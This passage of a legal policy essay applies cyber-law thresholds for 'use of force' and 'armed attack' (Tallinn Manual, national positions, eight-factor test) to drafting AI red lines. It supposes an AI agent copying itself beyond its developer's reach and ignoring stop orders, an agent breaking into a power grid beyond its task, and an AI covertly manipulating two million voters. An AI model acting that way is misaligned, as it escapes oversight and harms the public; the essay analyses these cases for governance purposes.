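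The size of the gap between the two thresholds depends on the kind of harm. The experts agreed that any use of force that injures or kills people, or damages or destroys property, has the scale and effects of an armed attack. In the same commentary they also say that the harm must be "significant", and concede that the law does not fix exactly where that point lies. But physical harm above a trivial level is also enough for a use of force. On this reading, the two thresholds are almost the same for operations that kill people or destroy buildings. The uses of force that fall short of an armed attack are mainly arming and training fighters, causing minor damage, and perhaps some operations that destroy nothing.

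### How many states have adopted the test

Schmitt and Pakkam cite ten states that expressly use scale and effects to identify a use of force, including Canada, Germany, Ireland and New Zealand, and do not claim the list is complete. The African Union adopted the same approach for its members collectively, and NATO included it in its 2020 doctrine for cyberspace operations.

ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports on a survey by Agnes Kasper, head of CCDCOE's law branch, and Karine Veersalu, a former researcher there. The survey found that by early 2026, 27 of NATO's 32 members had taken a position on how international law applies to cyber operations. Seventeen had published their own, and ten were covered only by a joint EU declaration of November 2024. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published no position.

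The figure of 27 counts allies with any position on the law, not just those that support the test. Kasper and Veersalu warn that the positions differ in detail and that silence on a point is not agreement. They do find that the allied positions judge force by its effects, not its means, and that most separate force from armed attack, with the United States as the outlier. Richard Visek, then acting legal adviser at the State Department, acknowledged this difference in a lecture in April 2024. A survey of NATO members also cannot show what China or Russia thinks.

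One of the national positions collected in CCDCOE's *Use of force* accepts that a cyber operation may be force if its impact is similar to that of a conventional attack. But it urges caution with such analogies, because no state was generally understood to have claimed that a cyberattack had broken the rule against the use of force. Governments had hardly used the test, though they have largely agreed on its wording.

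### Version A and a bombed substation

To apply Rule 69 to version A of the grid case, a lawyer needs a conventional operation to compare it with. Suppose a foreign aircraft bombs a substation in the same region and causes the same outage, deaths and losses. The bombing would clearly be a use of force.

Version A has all the same results as the bombing except the wrecked substation, but that damage is what makes the bombing easy to classify as a use of force. In the Tallinn experts' view, the bombing would have been a use of force even if engineers had rerouted the supply and nobody had lost power, even briefly.

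The deaths might be enough to count as force even without physical damage. The United States, for example, counts cyber operations that "proximately result in death". Here, too, the answer depends on whether the intrusion or the failed generator caused the deaths. If the deaths count, version A probably crosses both thresholds, because the experts consider killing people enough for an armed attack. If they do not, the only remaining effect is an outage that caused no physical damage, which may not be force at all. Only a government that treats disruption as force but reserves armed attack for something worse could place version A between the two thresholds.

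The states that use the comparison would not all give the same answer. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that a cyberattack is force if it does "the kind of physical damage that dropping a bomb or firing a missile would". Leaving the deaths aside, version A fails that test. It also falls short of Poland's example, "permanent and significant damage" to a power plant. But Norway has said that digital sabotage of a power grid could be force if it severely disrupts the functioning of the state.

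The bomb may also be the wrong comparison. A closer one is a foreign agent who walks into the control room, switches off the supply, locks the operators out and leaves. His visit would have exactly the same results as version A, including the undamaged equipment. But whether he used force is also debatable, so this comparison doesn't settle the dispute. Rule 69 works well when a similar conventional operation has already been classified. Here the agent's visit is similar but hasn't been classified, while the bombing, which has, differs in one important respect.

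### What an AI harm would be compared with

The comparison rule prohibits a cyber operation if a conventional operation of comparable scale and effects is already prohibited. A cyber operation that destroys a power station is unlawful because bombing one already was. Drafters of an AI red line could use the same method, comparing the harm an AI causes to an act of war or to an industrial disaster that every government already regards as intolerable.

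The scale-and-effects test is straightforward to apply to mass death. If an AI system designs a pathogen, somebody releases it, and ten thousand people die, the outbreak can be compared to a biological attack by older methods. The Tallinn experts noted universal agreement that chemical, biological and radiological attacks can be armed attacks if they are large enough, even though nothing explodes. Governments could disagree about who was responsible for the AI-designed outbreak, but they could hardly disagree about whether the harm was of a forbidden kind.

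The scale-and-effects test is much harder to apply to a system beyond its operator's control. Suppose that an AI agent copies itself to servers its developer cannot reach and keeps working after the developer orders it to stop, but has so far hurt nobody. One could compare it to a mutinous army unit, but a mutiny is first a problem for the state whose soldiers have rebelled, and other states have no complaint until the unit crosses a border or shoots someone. One could also compare it to a virus that escapes from a laboratory, which becomes a disaster when people fall ill. Before that, the laboratory has broken its safety rules, which are conduct-based lines that somebody had to write in advance.

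Both comparisons depend entirely on the harm that follows the loss of control. Burnham's first guardrail and the Beijing scientists' ban on unauthorised copying suggest that the loss of control is itself the breach. A comparison with conventional harm cannot support that view, because there is no earlier event of the same kind that states have already agreed to forbid. Waiting for a comparable harm would also defeat the purpose of the red line if the fear is that nobody will be able to stop the system by then.

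Paragraph 228 may be a more useful precedent here than paragraph 195. The judges found that arming and training rebels was a use of force without measuring the harm that the training had caused, and a ban on releasing a system that copies itself could also apply without a measurement of harm. But the judges could rely on a resolution in which states had already listed the forbidden kinds of support, and states have not yet agreed on such a list for AI.

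## Which harms count when nothing is destroyed

In version A of the grid case, the intrusion damaged no equipment. If the hospital's failed generator caused the eight deaths, rather than the intrusion, the remaining harms are five days without electricity and $1.4 billion in lost business. Governments disagree about whether such losses can amount to force. They agree most about harm that resembles the effects of a bomb, less about systems that stop working without physical damage, and least about money and data.

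### Death and physical damage

No government disputes that a state can use force by killing people or wrecking objects through a computer, but governments differ in how they describe the amount of damage required. The Tallinn experts excluded only trivial physical harm, while the United States refers to "significant destruction". Iran's armed forces, whom Schmitt and Pakkam quote, require material damage in a "widespread and grave manner". For armed attack, which has a higher threshold than force, Finland requires death, injury or substantial material damage and adds that nobody can set "a precise quantitative threshold". An intrusion that burned out a single transformer might therefore count as force for the Tallinn experts but not for Iran.

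The boundary of this category is also not entirely clear. Norway lists the destruction of Covid-19 vaccine stockpiles among its examples of force. An intruder could destroy the vaccines by switching off their freezers, without damaging the freezers themselves.

### Loss of functionality

Lawyers call it loss of functionality when a system stops working, or works wrongly, without being physically damaged. Norway comes close to saying that this can be a use of force. In its 2021 position, included in CCDCOE's collection, it says that "severe disruption to the functioning of the State" could be force, and gives the example of ransomware in a power grid or telecommunications network, whether the government or a private company owns it.

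Ireland said in 2023 that force may include "significant impairment of functionality of critical infrastructure" even without physical damage. It argued that lawyers must read a treaty in light of its object and purpose, and that the Charter's drafters may not have considered a heavily digitised world.

Italy's position is less clear. In 2021 it called loss of functionality a "controversial" basis for finding a use of force, though it thought that modern dependence on computers could justify including it. But its definition of an armed attack, which Schmitt quotes in his Lieber Institute survey, lists "disruption in the functioning of critical infrastructure" alongside death and physical damage. Every armed attack is also a use of force, so Italy appears to accept loss of functionality at the higher threshold while calling it controversial at the lower one. The inconsistency may only be loose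 drafting, but a government accused of attacking Italy would certainly raise it.

Singapore said in 2021 that an operation that destroys nothing might even be an armed attack "in certain limited circumstances", and gave the example of a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure. France has said since 2019 that it does not rule out treating an operation without physical effects as force. Poland's examples of force include switching off a missile defence system, which is a loss of functionality in a military target. Israel has said only that there may be room to examine whether an operation without physical effects can be force.

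These positions depend heavily on how long an outage lasts and how easily the victim can undo it. Both factors also matter in NATO's 2020 doctrine for cyberspace operations, which Schmitt analyses in the Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020). Under the doctrine, temporary disruption would generally not be force unless it prepares the way for a conventional attack. The lawyers Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó, whom Schmitt and Pakkam quote, suggest a stricter test for armed attack. The operation must prevent, or clearly aim to prevent, a state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period. The harm must also be hard to reverse, and a state or an organised armed group must be responsible. Version A would probably fail this test, because the blackout affected one region and ended after five days with the equipment intact.

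In *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025), the foreign ministry leaves open what amounts to force. But it treats an operation that causes loss of functionality as an "attack" under the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians once a war has begun. A government might recognise this harm in one body of law and hesitate in the other because a wide definition of "attack" restrains more of what soldiers do in wartime, while a wide definition of "armed attack" under Article 51 gives more states a right to respond with force.

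### Economic collapse

At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Brazil proposed extending the UN Charter's ban on force to economic measures, and the other delegations rejected the proposal. The Charter's text suggests that they saw economic pressure as different from force. In the preamble, states promise not to use "armed force" except in the common interest, and Article 41 lists breaking off economic relations, along with cutting communications, as a measure short of armed force. The drafters were trying to prevent another world war, and economic pressure was one of the main things a government could do instead of fighting. A ban on economic coercion would also have been almost impossible to limit, since an embargo, a frozen bank account or even a steep tariff can coerce a weaker country.

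According to the CCDCOE manual, states negotiating the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations again considered whether force included "all forms of pressure, including those of a political or economic character", and decided that it did not.

Cyber operations reopened the question because they let a government cause sudden economic harm in another country without a physical attack. A government that imposes an embargo withholds its own trade, and the harm reaches the other country slowly, through markets, while its merchants look for new suppliers. Closing another country's banks in an afternoon used to require bombers or saboteurs, but a government can now do it remotely with a cyber operation. The loss is economic, as with an embargo, but the method is much closer to sabotage. Estonia's president made a related point in 2019, saying that the digitalisation of services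 can "lower the threshold for harmful effects".

A 2009 judgment of the International Court of Justice could also support reading "force" in a new way. In a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation, the court held that parties who put generic terms into a treaty of unlimited duration presumably meant the meaning of those terms to evolve. "Force" is a generic term, and the Charter has no end date. But states twice considered this particular extension and refused it, so it is awkward to presume that they intended it all along.

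The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether a cyber operation that makes the New York Stock Exchange crash would be an armed attack. Some refused to call it one because they did not accept that financial loss alone is damage. Others thought the consequences would be catastrophic enough to make it an armed attack, whatever the kind of harm.

A few governments have since answered, with varying degrees of commitment:

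- The Netherlands said in 2019 that "at this time it cannot be ruled out" that an operation with very serious financial or economic impact is force. Its own advisory bodies had written in 2011 that purely economic pressure is not.
- Denmark used similar words in 2023. Its example is an operation that makes a state's financial system malfunction and so causes significant economic damage, but it refers more broadly to "economic or political coercion", the very thing that states excluded in 1945 and 1970.
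- Norway went further and said that sabotage of a banking system, or other operations causing "widespread economic effects and destabilisation", may be force.
- France said in 2019 that an operation causing "significant physical or economic damage" could be an armed attack.
- Finland said in 2020 that the collapse of a financial system "merits further consideration". Like Ireland, it appeals to the Charter's object and purpose, but it takes that purpose to be preventing armed escalation, which is a reason for caution.

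Schmitt describes France as the first state to hold "unequivocally" that an armed attack need not cause physical damage or injury. The French sentence he relies on supports him, but the next one gives the example of an operation that could paralyse whole sectors of the country, trigger disasters "and ... cause many victims". A lawyer could therefore read the victims as part of what France requires.

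Five governments are also a small sample. Digital Watch, an online service that follows internet policy, reports from a 2025 UN meeting that more than 30 countries and two regional bodies had developed positions on how international law applies to cyber operations. The number of NATO members willing to consider economic harm may be larger too. The survey by Kasper and Veersalu, as summarised by ComplexDiscovery, notes new positions from Belgium in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026. It finds that many allies would weigh severe non-physical consequences, including economic ones, though this does not mean they would treat such consequences as enough.

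A note in a Colorado law review, *Cyberattacks, Modern Sovereignty Violations, and the Disadvantage to Developing States*, argues for a wider rule on grounds of fairness. Developing countries have weaker cyber defences and less diplomatic influence, so a rule that recognises only physical damage leaves them exposed. This is a drawback of Finland's caution. But a wider rule on force would help these countries only if they could act on it, and on the majority view they still could not use force in response to an operation that falls short of an armed attack.

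### Corrupted and deleted data

Suppose the intruder had left the power on but erased the grid operator's records. The computers would still run and nobody would be hurt. None of the national positions from 2012 to 2023 in CCDCOE's collection treats the deletion or alteration of data as force by itself.

Deleting or altering data can still count as harm because of its consequences. If an intruder wipes bank ledgers, payments stop, causing economic harm. If the intruder changes the blood groups in a hospital's files, patients may die. Data that is valuable in itself, such as a national archive or a land registry with no backup, is harder to classify. Its loss might cause more lasting trouble than a five-day blackout, yet it fits none of the categories that governments have discussed.

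The debate is further along in the law of armed conflict, where lawyers ask whether data counts as an "object", which would bar soldiers from attacking civilian data. Colombia considers civilian data "generally protected" unless it becomes a legitimate military target. NATO's 2020 doctrine does not address the issue, and Schmitt suspects the allies would not have agreed on a position. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), discusses data deletion together with loss of functionality, and wants governments to share legal analyses of what happened in real conflicts. That would help, because the debate has so far relied mainly on invented examples.

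### Eight factors and the questions they ask

The Tallinn experts meant their eight factors for cases that are neither clearly force nor clearly just an inconvenience. Schmitt had proposed six of them in 1999: severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, measurability and presumptive legitimacy, which the manual calls presumptive legality. The experts added military character and state involvement, and defined each factor with one or more questions.

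Severity is the only factor that can settle a case alone. An operation that causes more than trivial physical harm is always a use of force, and one that causes only inconvenience or irritation never is. Between those extremes, the experts looked at the scope, duration and intensity of the consequences, and at how far they affect critical national interests. The other seven factors can therefore change the answer only in these middle cases, which include version A if the deaths do not count.

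The manual doesn't score the factors, but a simple points system can show how much depends on the importance a lawyer gives each one. Two hypothetical lawyers agree on every fact and finding. They assume that the intruders belonged to a civilian intelligence agency, and they leave out the deaths. Each lawyer distributes 100 points among the eight factors. A factor counts for its full points if it favours calling the operation a use of force, and for none if it doesn't. Severity counts for half its points because the outage was long but broke nothing. If a lawyer's total is more than 50, that lawyer calls the operation a use of force.

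| Factor | Question | Finding in version A | First lawyer's points | Second lawyer's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How many people died, how large was the area and how much damage was there? | Half: a long regional outage, but no damage | 30 | 40 |
| Immediacy | How soon did the effects appear, and how quickly did they fade? | For: the power failed at once | 10 | 5 |
| Directness | Did the act itself cause the effects, or did other causes contribute? | For: the intruders cut the power themselves | 10 | 5 |
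| Invasiveness | Did the intruders enter a network meant to be secure, inside the target country? | For: they entered the grid's control computers | 15 | 5 |
| Measurability | Can anyone quantify the effects and separate them from other events? | For: the outage had a clear length and area | 5 | 5 |
| Military character | Did the military carry out the operation, or were the armed forces its target? | Against: a civilian agency and a civilian grid | 5 | 15 |
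| State involvement | How closely was a state involved? | For: the state's own agency did it | 15 | 5 |
| Presumptive legality | Have states generally treated this kind of act as force, or as something the law allows? | Against: they have not generally called it force | 10 | 20 |

The first lawyer's total is 70 points, so version A is force. The second lawyer's is 45, so it is not.

Both sets of weights are defensible. The first lawyer thinks the prohibition exists to keep states from reaching into each other's territory and disabling what people depend on. Deep intrusion by a government agency is close to what she thinks it is meant to prevent, and it matters little whether the intruders were military. She could cite Norway and Ireland. The second lawyer thinks "force" still means something like military force, and that states should be slow to extend it to acts they have not called force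 before. He gives little weight to invasiveness because spies break into the same computers without using force, and little to state involvement because it shows who acted and not what they did. He could cite the United States, whose Defense Department lawyers in 2020 were still comparing the damage from cyber operations with that of a missile or a mine.

The points also show why severity needs its special role. If the same agency had cut the power for one minute, the first lawyer would give severity no points, but her other factors would still add up to 55. Without the experts' rule about mere inconvenience, she would have to call the outage a use of force.

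### Objections to the list, and Schmitt's reply

The experts did not say how much weight each factor should get, so a lawyer can choose the weights after learning which answer the client wants. Schmitt and Pakkam accept that the weight of each factor depends on the circumstances. Judges treat many legal standards this way, but it does less harm in court, where the judge chooses the weights, than it does here, where the victim and the accused each choose their own.

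Governments do not use the same list either. Denmark adopts all eight Tallinn factors but concedes that few states have publicly endorsed them. Norway uses them and adds the nature of the target. Germany keeps three of them and adds how well organised the operation was. France considers, among other things, the circumstances, the origin of the operation and whether the instigator was military. NATO adds reversibility. The United States has used two lists. Its 2021 statement to the UN includes the attacker's intent, but the handbook that its navy, marines and coast guard issued in 2022 repeats the eight Tallinn factors, which do not include intent. Schmitt and Pakkam say that states "pick and choose" and conclude that there is "no consensus recipe". No government treats its list as complete. Schmitt and Pakkam find this somewhat reassuring because it makes rival schools less likely, but it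 also lets a government add whatever factor it needs.

A deeper objection is that half the factors describe the actor or the means rather than the effects. The experts also mentioned further considerations, including the attacker's identity, its record of cyber operations and the political climate. If those count, the same blackout could be force if a rival caused it but not if a friend did. Presumptive legality is also nearly circular, because it makes whether an act is force depend on whether states generally call that kind of act force.

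Schmitt replies that the critics misunderstand the purpose of the list. The experts offered it as a forecast of how governments will judge an operation, not as a set of legal criteria. On this view, factors about the actor belong on the list because governments care who attacked them, and the lack of weights is not a flaw because nobody can predict what will matter most to a foreign ministry in a crisis.

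This is a good answer to the complaint that the list is not purely about effects, but a weaker answer to the others. A forecast is useful if it is usually right, and governments have judged too few real operations for anyone to check whether this one is. The list is also becoming a guide for making the judgments it was meant to predict. Denmark calls the factors "useful reference points" for discussing the definition of force, and the American naval handbook presents them as elements that inform a state's determination.

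In 1999 Schmitt thought that an armed attack required physical damage or injury, but he has since dropped that requirement. He reports that officials in many countries privately agree that the severity of a harm matters more than its type. Outsiders cannot verify his report, and few governments have taken this position in public.

### A list for mass manipulation

Drafters of an AI red line might want a similar list for harms that destroy nothing. Mass manipulation is a hard case. Suppose a company's AI system holds private conversations with two million voters before an election and tries to change how they vote without telling them.

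Cyber law has no suitable category that drafters of AI red lines could copy for operations that influence the public but destroy nothing. The Tallinn experts said that psychological operations "intended solely to undermine confidence in a government or economy" are not a use of force if they destroy nothing. Spreading false news on the eve of an election can be unlawful intervention, but only if it is coercive and a state is responsible. The fixed thresholds in AI statutes count deaths and money, so they would not capture the harm from such operations either.

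Severity is hard even to estimate here. Take a two-candidate race decided by 30,000 votes. If the conversations raised one candidate's support among the two million voters by one percentage point, 20,000 people changed sides. That moves the margin by 40,000 votes, enough to reverse the result. But to detect a one-point shift in an evenly divided electorate, with the usual statistical safeguards, a researcher would need about 39,000 people who had talked to the system and another 39,000 comparable people who had not. After the election there may be no comparable group, because the system chose whom to approach. The ballot is secret, so the researcher would have to rely on what people say they did. Both campaigns were also trying to persuade the same voters.

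The Tallinn experts raise this problem when they ask, under measurability, how certain the calculation of effects is and whether the effects are distinct from those of "parallel or competing actions". In their list for cyber operations, effects that are uncertain or hard to separate from others make a finding of force less likely. Applying the same test to manipulation would be perverse, because the most skilful manipulator would leave the least measurable harm.

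A list for this kind of harm would therefore need questions that investigators can answer without knowing how the election would otherwise have gone:

- How many people did the system reach, how often, and over what period?
- Did it hide that it was an AI, who was operating it or what it was trying to achieve?
- Which decision was it trying to influence, and can people make that decision again if it turns out to be tainted?
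- How large a change in behaviour do the best studies suggest, and how wide is the margin of error?
- Did the developer keep records that an outside investigator could use?

The drafters would also have to say how the answers combine, which the Tallinn experts did not do. For example, they might make covert contact with more than a stated number of voters a breach, whether or not anyone can prove that it changed the result. The line would then be based partly on conduct, and the estimated effect would determine how serious the breach was. The question about records needs its own rule. If the developer kept no logs, the investigators should presume the larger reach, because otherwise every developer would have a reason not to keep them.

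## Cause, intent and the adding up of small harms

Eight people died in the grid case after a hospital's backup generator failed during the blackout. A lawyer who judges the intrusion by its effects must first decide whether those deaths were among them. International lawyers seldom faced this problem with conventional weapons. Buchan observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) that when a state drops a bomb, both the cause of the damage and the intention behind it are usually plain. Both may be unclear when a state uses computer code, and even more so when it uses AI.

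### How far the harm may be from the act

The United States counts cyber activities that "proximately result" in death, injury or significant destruction. Proximate cause is an Anglo-American legal term for a cause close enough to the harm that the law holds somebody responsible. The American position does not define how close that is. The attacker's lawyer would argue that the failure of a badly maintained generator broke the causal link between the intrusion and the deaths. The victim's lawyer would reply that hospitals own generators because blackouts kill patients, so a generator's failure does not excuse whoever cut the power.

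Australia's formula, reproduced by CCDCOE, covers the "intended or reasonably expected direct and indirect consequences" of an operation, so indirect deaths count if the attacker should have expected them. The Tallinn experts took a similar view of armed attacks and counted every reasonably foreseeable consequence. If an intruder tampers with a water purification plant, for example, the sickness and death of people who drink the water count. In international law, "foreseeable" usually means what the responsible party should have foreseen at the time of the act, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium*, a discussion of the rules on civilian harm in war.

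Much depends on how broadly a lawyer describes the harm. Suppose the region has twenty hospitals, and each generator has a 5 per cent chance of failing during a five-day outage, independently of the others. A failure at any particular hospital is unlikely, but the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. The attacker should therefore expect at least one generator to fail, and under the Australian wording the eight deaths probably count as effects of the intrusion.

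France refers to the "actual or intended effects" of an operation, but only as one of several criteria for operations that cause no physical damage. The phrase does not specify how remote an effect may be, but it allows a lawyer to consider what the attacker was trying to do as well as what happened.

### Malware that spreads and an attack that fails

Suppose a state sends malware to disable its enemy's army computers, but the program spreads to a neutral neighbour and shuts down hospitals there, and patients die. The NotPetya malware spread far beyond Ukraine in a similar way in 2017. Under the Australian formula, the neighbour's lawyers would ask whether the program could copy itself between networks. If it could, the attacker should have expected it to spread. Under the American formula, they would argue about whether the deaths were closely enough connected to the launch.

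If a cyber operation against one state also harms a neighbour, most of the Tallinn experts would let the neighbour defend itself with force when the harm is large enough, even if the intended target has suffered no armed attack. In the CCDCOE commentary, the majority also regard the attacker's intention as irrelevant and consider only scale and effects. Some experts disagreed, and refused to call a spying operation that unexpectedly wrecks the target's computers an armed attack.

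Most writers on Article 2(4) disagree with that majority. Buchan finds that they tend to require hostile intent towards the state that suffers the harm, so the attacker would not have used force against the neighbour. Under a looser test, which requires only an intent to use force against somebody, it would have. Even the stricter test covers harm that was virtually certain to follow, whether or not the attacker wanted it.

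Suppose an intruder programs a railway's controls so that two trains will collide, but an alert dispatcher stops them before anyone is hurt. Israel says that an operation can be force if it is "expected to cause" physical damage, injury or death, and gives almost this example. Australia would also count the intended collision. The American formula covers an "imminent threat" of death as well as death itself, so it probably applies until the dispatcher steps in. Buchan treats Article 2(4) as a rule about harmful effects, which suggests that the failed attack is not a use of force at all. It might still be an unlawful threat, but the Tallinn experts think a threat has to communicate something, which a saboteur who hopes to go unnoticed does not do.

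A red line that covers only actual harm would have the same gap. The drafters could close it by also covering harm that somebody intended or should have expected an act to cause.

### Whose act it is

All these formulas assume that a state acted, because Article 2(4) binds only states. A state is responsible for its soldiers and spies even when they exceed their orders, but not for private hackers it does not instruct, direct or control. A government that knowingly lets such hackers work from its territory may be breaking a different rule, but that alone does not make it responsible for their attack. Attribution also needs proof, and the United States warns that an attacker can pose as somebody else or make an operation seem to come from another country.

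Article 51 refers to an armed attack without saying who must commit it. Governments disagree about whether a group acting independently of any state can commit one. Schmitt and Pakkam put Brazil and the African Union's members among those who say it cannot, and the International Court of Justice suggested the same in 2004 and 2005. Brazil argues that online attacks are so hard to attribute that nobody could check whether a state was abusing the right of self-defence. The United States, Germany, Denmark, Italy, Poland and Britain say a private group can commit an armed attack, and they can point to NATO's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. France says a state must be behind the attack, yet it invoked self-defence against the Islamic State group in Syria, calling the group a "quasi-State".

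Most of the Tallinn experts sided with the United States. They also went beyond terrorism and would allow self-defence against operations by "information technology corporations or internet service providers" that reach the level of an armed attack. The developer in version B is such a corporation. If intention is also irrelevant, an accident caused by its AI agent could be an armed attack, and the victim could claim a right to use force inside the developer's home country.

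The same experts attached conditions that would make this unlikely. The victim must normally ask the host government to stop the agent, and may act there without consent only if that government is unable or unwilling to do so. France and Brazil reject even that exception. Force must also be necessary, which it is not if the developer can switch the agent off. But force would meet that condition if the developer could no longer stop the agent, which is the case that most worries advocates of red lines.

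### When small operations count together

An attacker who knows where the threshold lies can stay below it and strike repeatedly. Lawyers address this problem with the theory of "accumulation of effects", also called the "pin-prick" theory. The Tallinn experts agreed that a victim may treat several small incidents as one composite armed attack if the same originator, or originators acting in concert, carried them out, the incidents are related, and together they are large enough. The victim needs "convincing evidence" that all three conditions are met.

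France and Singapore accept the idea on similar terms. France requires the attacks to be coordinated and to come from one entity or several acting in concert. Singapore would also count cyberattacks and conventional attacks together. NATO's leaders said in their 2023 Vilnius summit communiqué that a "single or cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could amount to an armed attack and lead them to invoke Article 5. They did not mention a common originator, but said they would decide case by case. Schmitt and Pakkam report that the states that have addressed the issue agree, but quote only France, Singapore and NATO.

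The International Court of Justice (2003) considered a series of incidents in the *Oil Platforms* case. American warships destroyed three Iranian offshore oil complexes in 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War. The United States said it was defending itself after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker near Kuwait and a mine damaged one of its warships. It blamed Iran for both, and for a string of earlier incidents.

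The judges found that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile. They then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Iran was behind the missile and the earlier incidents. They concluded that even together these did not amount to an armed attack, partly because nobody had shown that Iran laid its mines to hit American ships. They also found that the American strikes were neither necessary nor proportionate.

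Lawyers who support accumulation point out that the judges were willing to add the incidents up. This gives the theory only modest support, because judges who reject a claim on its facts need not decide whether the theory behind it is sound. *The Oil Platforms Case*, an article on the judgment, criticises the Court for treating self-defence inadequately, and on accumulation the criticism seems fair. The judgment is also hard to reconcile with the Tallinn majority's view of intent, since the judges considered whom the mines were meant for.

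Adding up small incidents carries its own risk, because a government that wants to use force can search its records for old intrusions and call them a series. The experts and governments quoted don't set a period within which the incidents must occur or explain what makes them "related". But without some form of accumulation, an attacker could do unlimited damage in small instalments and never face a forcible response.

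### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Buchan applies the dispute over intent to what he calls "unintended engagements", in which an AI system does something that neither its developer nor its user meant it to do. In one of his examples, a state sends a drone to kill a terrorist in another country, but faulty facial recognition leads it to kill a civilian. In another, somebody puts stickers on a civilian building so that the system mistakes it for a military one.

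Those who argue that a use of force requires hostile intent rely on three comparisons. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, a forerunner of the UN Charter, renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and states pursue policies deliberately. Forbidden intervention in another state's affairs requires coercion, which is hard to do unintentionally. A threat of force, which the Charter prohibits in the same article as the use of force, requires intent. Buchan answers that "force" is broader than "war", that violence need not be coercive, and that threatening force and using it are different acts. He concludes that a state should be responsible whether or not it was at fault.

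His answers show that the case for requiring intent is weak, but they do not settle the matter because, as he accepts, Article 2(4) does not mention intent. His conclusion also has a practical advantage. If a breach required hostile intent, a state could release a poorly tested system and escape responsibility for any harm the system caused by accident.

In version B it is hard to say whose intent would matter. The developer wanted its agent to complete a task, and the customer who set it wanted the result. The agent's logs may record steps that look like a plan to enter the grid, but no treaty treats software as a party with intentions. A developer could not reasonably expect to escape responsibility on the grounds that its product produced the plan. A red line that required human intent would therefore miss most of the accidents its supporters fear.

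The drafters could require foreseeability instead. Developers would then quote Buchan's account of why AI systems surprise people: flawed training data, behaviour that emerges only after release, and internal workings that nobody can fully explain. A developer could truthfully say that it did not foresee an attack on this grid, but would find it much harder to say the same about an agent with network access breaking into a computer somewhere. As with the hospital generators, the drafters would have to say how precisely someone must foresee the harm. If they required foresight only of the general kind of harm, and not of the exact route to it, most of these excuses would fail.

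Another option is to ignore fault when deciding whether a breach occurred and consider it only when deciding the penalty. Buchan takes a similar approach to states, but also requires a minimum level of seriousness so that trivial incidents do not count. A red line that ignored fault would need that minimum even more, since AI agents constantly make small mistakes.

### Whether copies of one model are one originator

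The Tallinn experts wrote their condition for people and organisations, which can agree to act together. Developers can run thousands of copies of one model at once. If a single company runs a thousand copies on one project, the company is the originator, however many copies it runs. If a thousand customers each run a copy and the copies never communicate, the customers have not acted in concert merely by using the same product.

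The comparison with crowbars fails when the harm comes from a flaw in the product itself. Copies of a model share learned weights, so a flaw in training can make all of them do the same harmful thing in similar situations without communicating. No customer chose that harm, and its common cause is the developer's training. It would make sense to treat the developer as the originator of harms that come from one flaw, and the customer as the originator of deliberate misuse. Copies might also exchange messages and divide up an attack, in which case they would be acting in concert in the ordinary sense, although no two humans had agreed on anything.

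A thousand small harms could then count as one breach. Suppose a flaw in a model that handles payments costs a thousand firms $1.2 million each. No single loss comes near a limit of $1 billion, but the losses from that flaw total $1.2 billion. But adding up every harm connected with a product would go too far. Any popular car model is eventually involved in more than five deaths, and nobody thinks its maker has caused a catastrophe. A workable rule would add up only harms that share a cause and fall within a stated period, such as a year.

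### The grid case as twenty short outages

Suppose the region loses power twenty times over ten weeks, for six hours each time. Each outage costs $70 million and eight of them lead to one death each, so the total is still 120 hours, eight deaths and $1.4 billion. The table shows how much of this harm can be added together, depending on who was responsible.

| Who caused the outages | Can they be added up under the Tallinn condition? | Largest total against one originator or joint group |
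|---|---|---|
| One state's cyber unit, following one plan | Yes | Eight deaths, $1.4 billion |
| Two states, ten outages each, without contact | Only each state's own ten | Four deaths, $700 million |
| Two states, ten outages each, in concert | Yes | Eight deaths, $1.4 billion |
| Twenty customers' copies of one model, with each customer as originator | No | One death, $70 million |
| The same copies, with the developer as originator because of a shared flaw | Yes | Eight deaths, $1.4 billion |

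In version A, adding up the outages helps the victim less than one might expect from the total harm. If the deaths count, the Tallinn experts would probably call even one fatal outage an armed attack, so the victim wouldn't need to combine them. If the deaths don't count, the victim has twenty outages that damaged nothing. Singapore, which refers to a "sustained and long-term outage", might dismiss a single six-hour outage but take a series of twenty more seriously. A government that requires physical damage would still find none, because combining the outages increases the amount of harm but doesn't change the type.

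Adding up the harms matters far more in version B if an AI agreement sets the limit at five deaths or $1 billion. No single outage reaches either figure, but the twenty together exceed both. Under a rule based on foreseeability, it also matters when the developer learned of the problem. The first outage may have been a surprise, but the developer can't say that about one that follows several others with the same cause. If the developer found out after the fifth outage, the remaining fifteen led to six deaths and cost $1.05 billion, so it exceeded both limits. If it found out only after the tenth, the remaining ten led to four deaths and cost $700 million, so it stayed below both.

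That would reward a developer for not looking. The drafters could prevent this by counting from the date a careful developer would have noticed, and by requiring developers to monitor their agents and report the first outage.

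## Acting before the harm occurs

A duty to report the first outage does not prevent that outage. If a red line counts only harm that has already happened, it can be crossed only after someone has suffered, which would be far too late for an engineered pandemic. The law on the use of force partly addresses this problem by letting a state defend itself against an attack that has not yet arrived. AI developers instead name the harm they fear and test whether a model is able to cause it.

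### When a state may act first

Article 51 does not mention acting before an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam find that states nevertheless generally accept an older customary right to respond to an imminent attack. They argue that it would be irrational to make a state suffer the first attack, but highly destabilising to let it use force whenever it felt threatened. The dispute is over what "imminent" means.

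The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that supplied rebels in Canada. In 1837, British forces crossed the border and destroyed the boat. In 1842, Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote to the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, that self-defence requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

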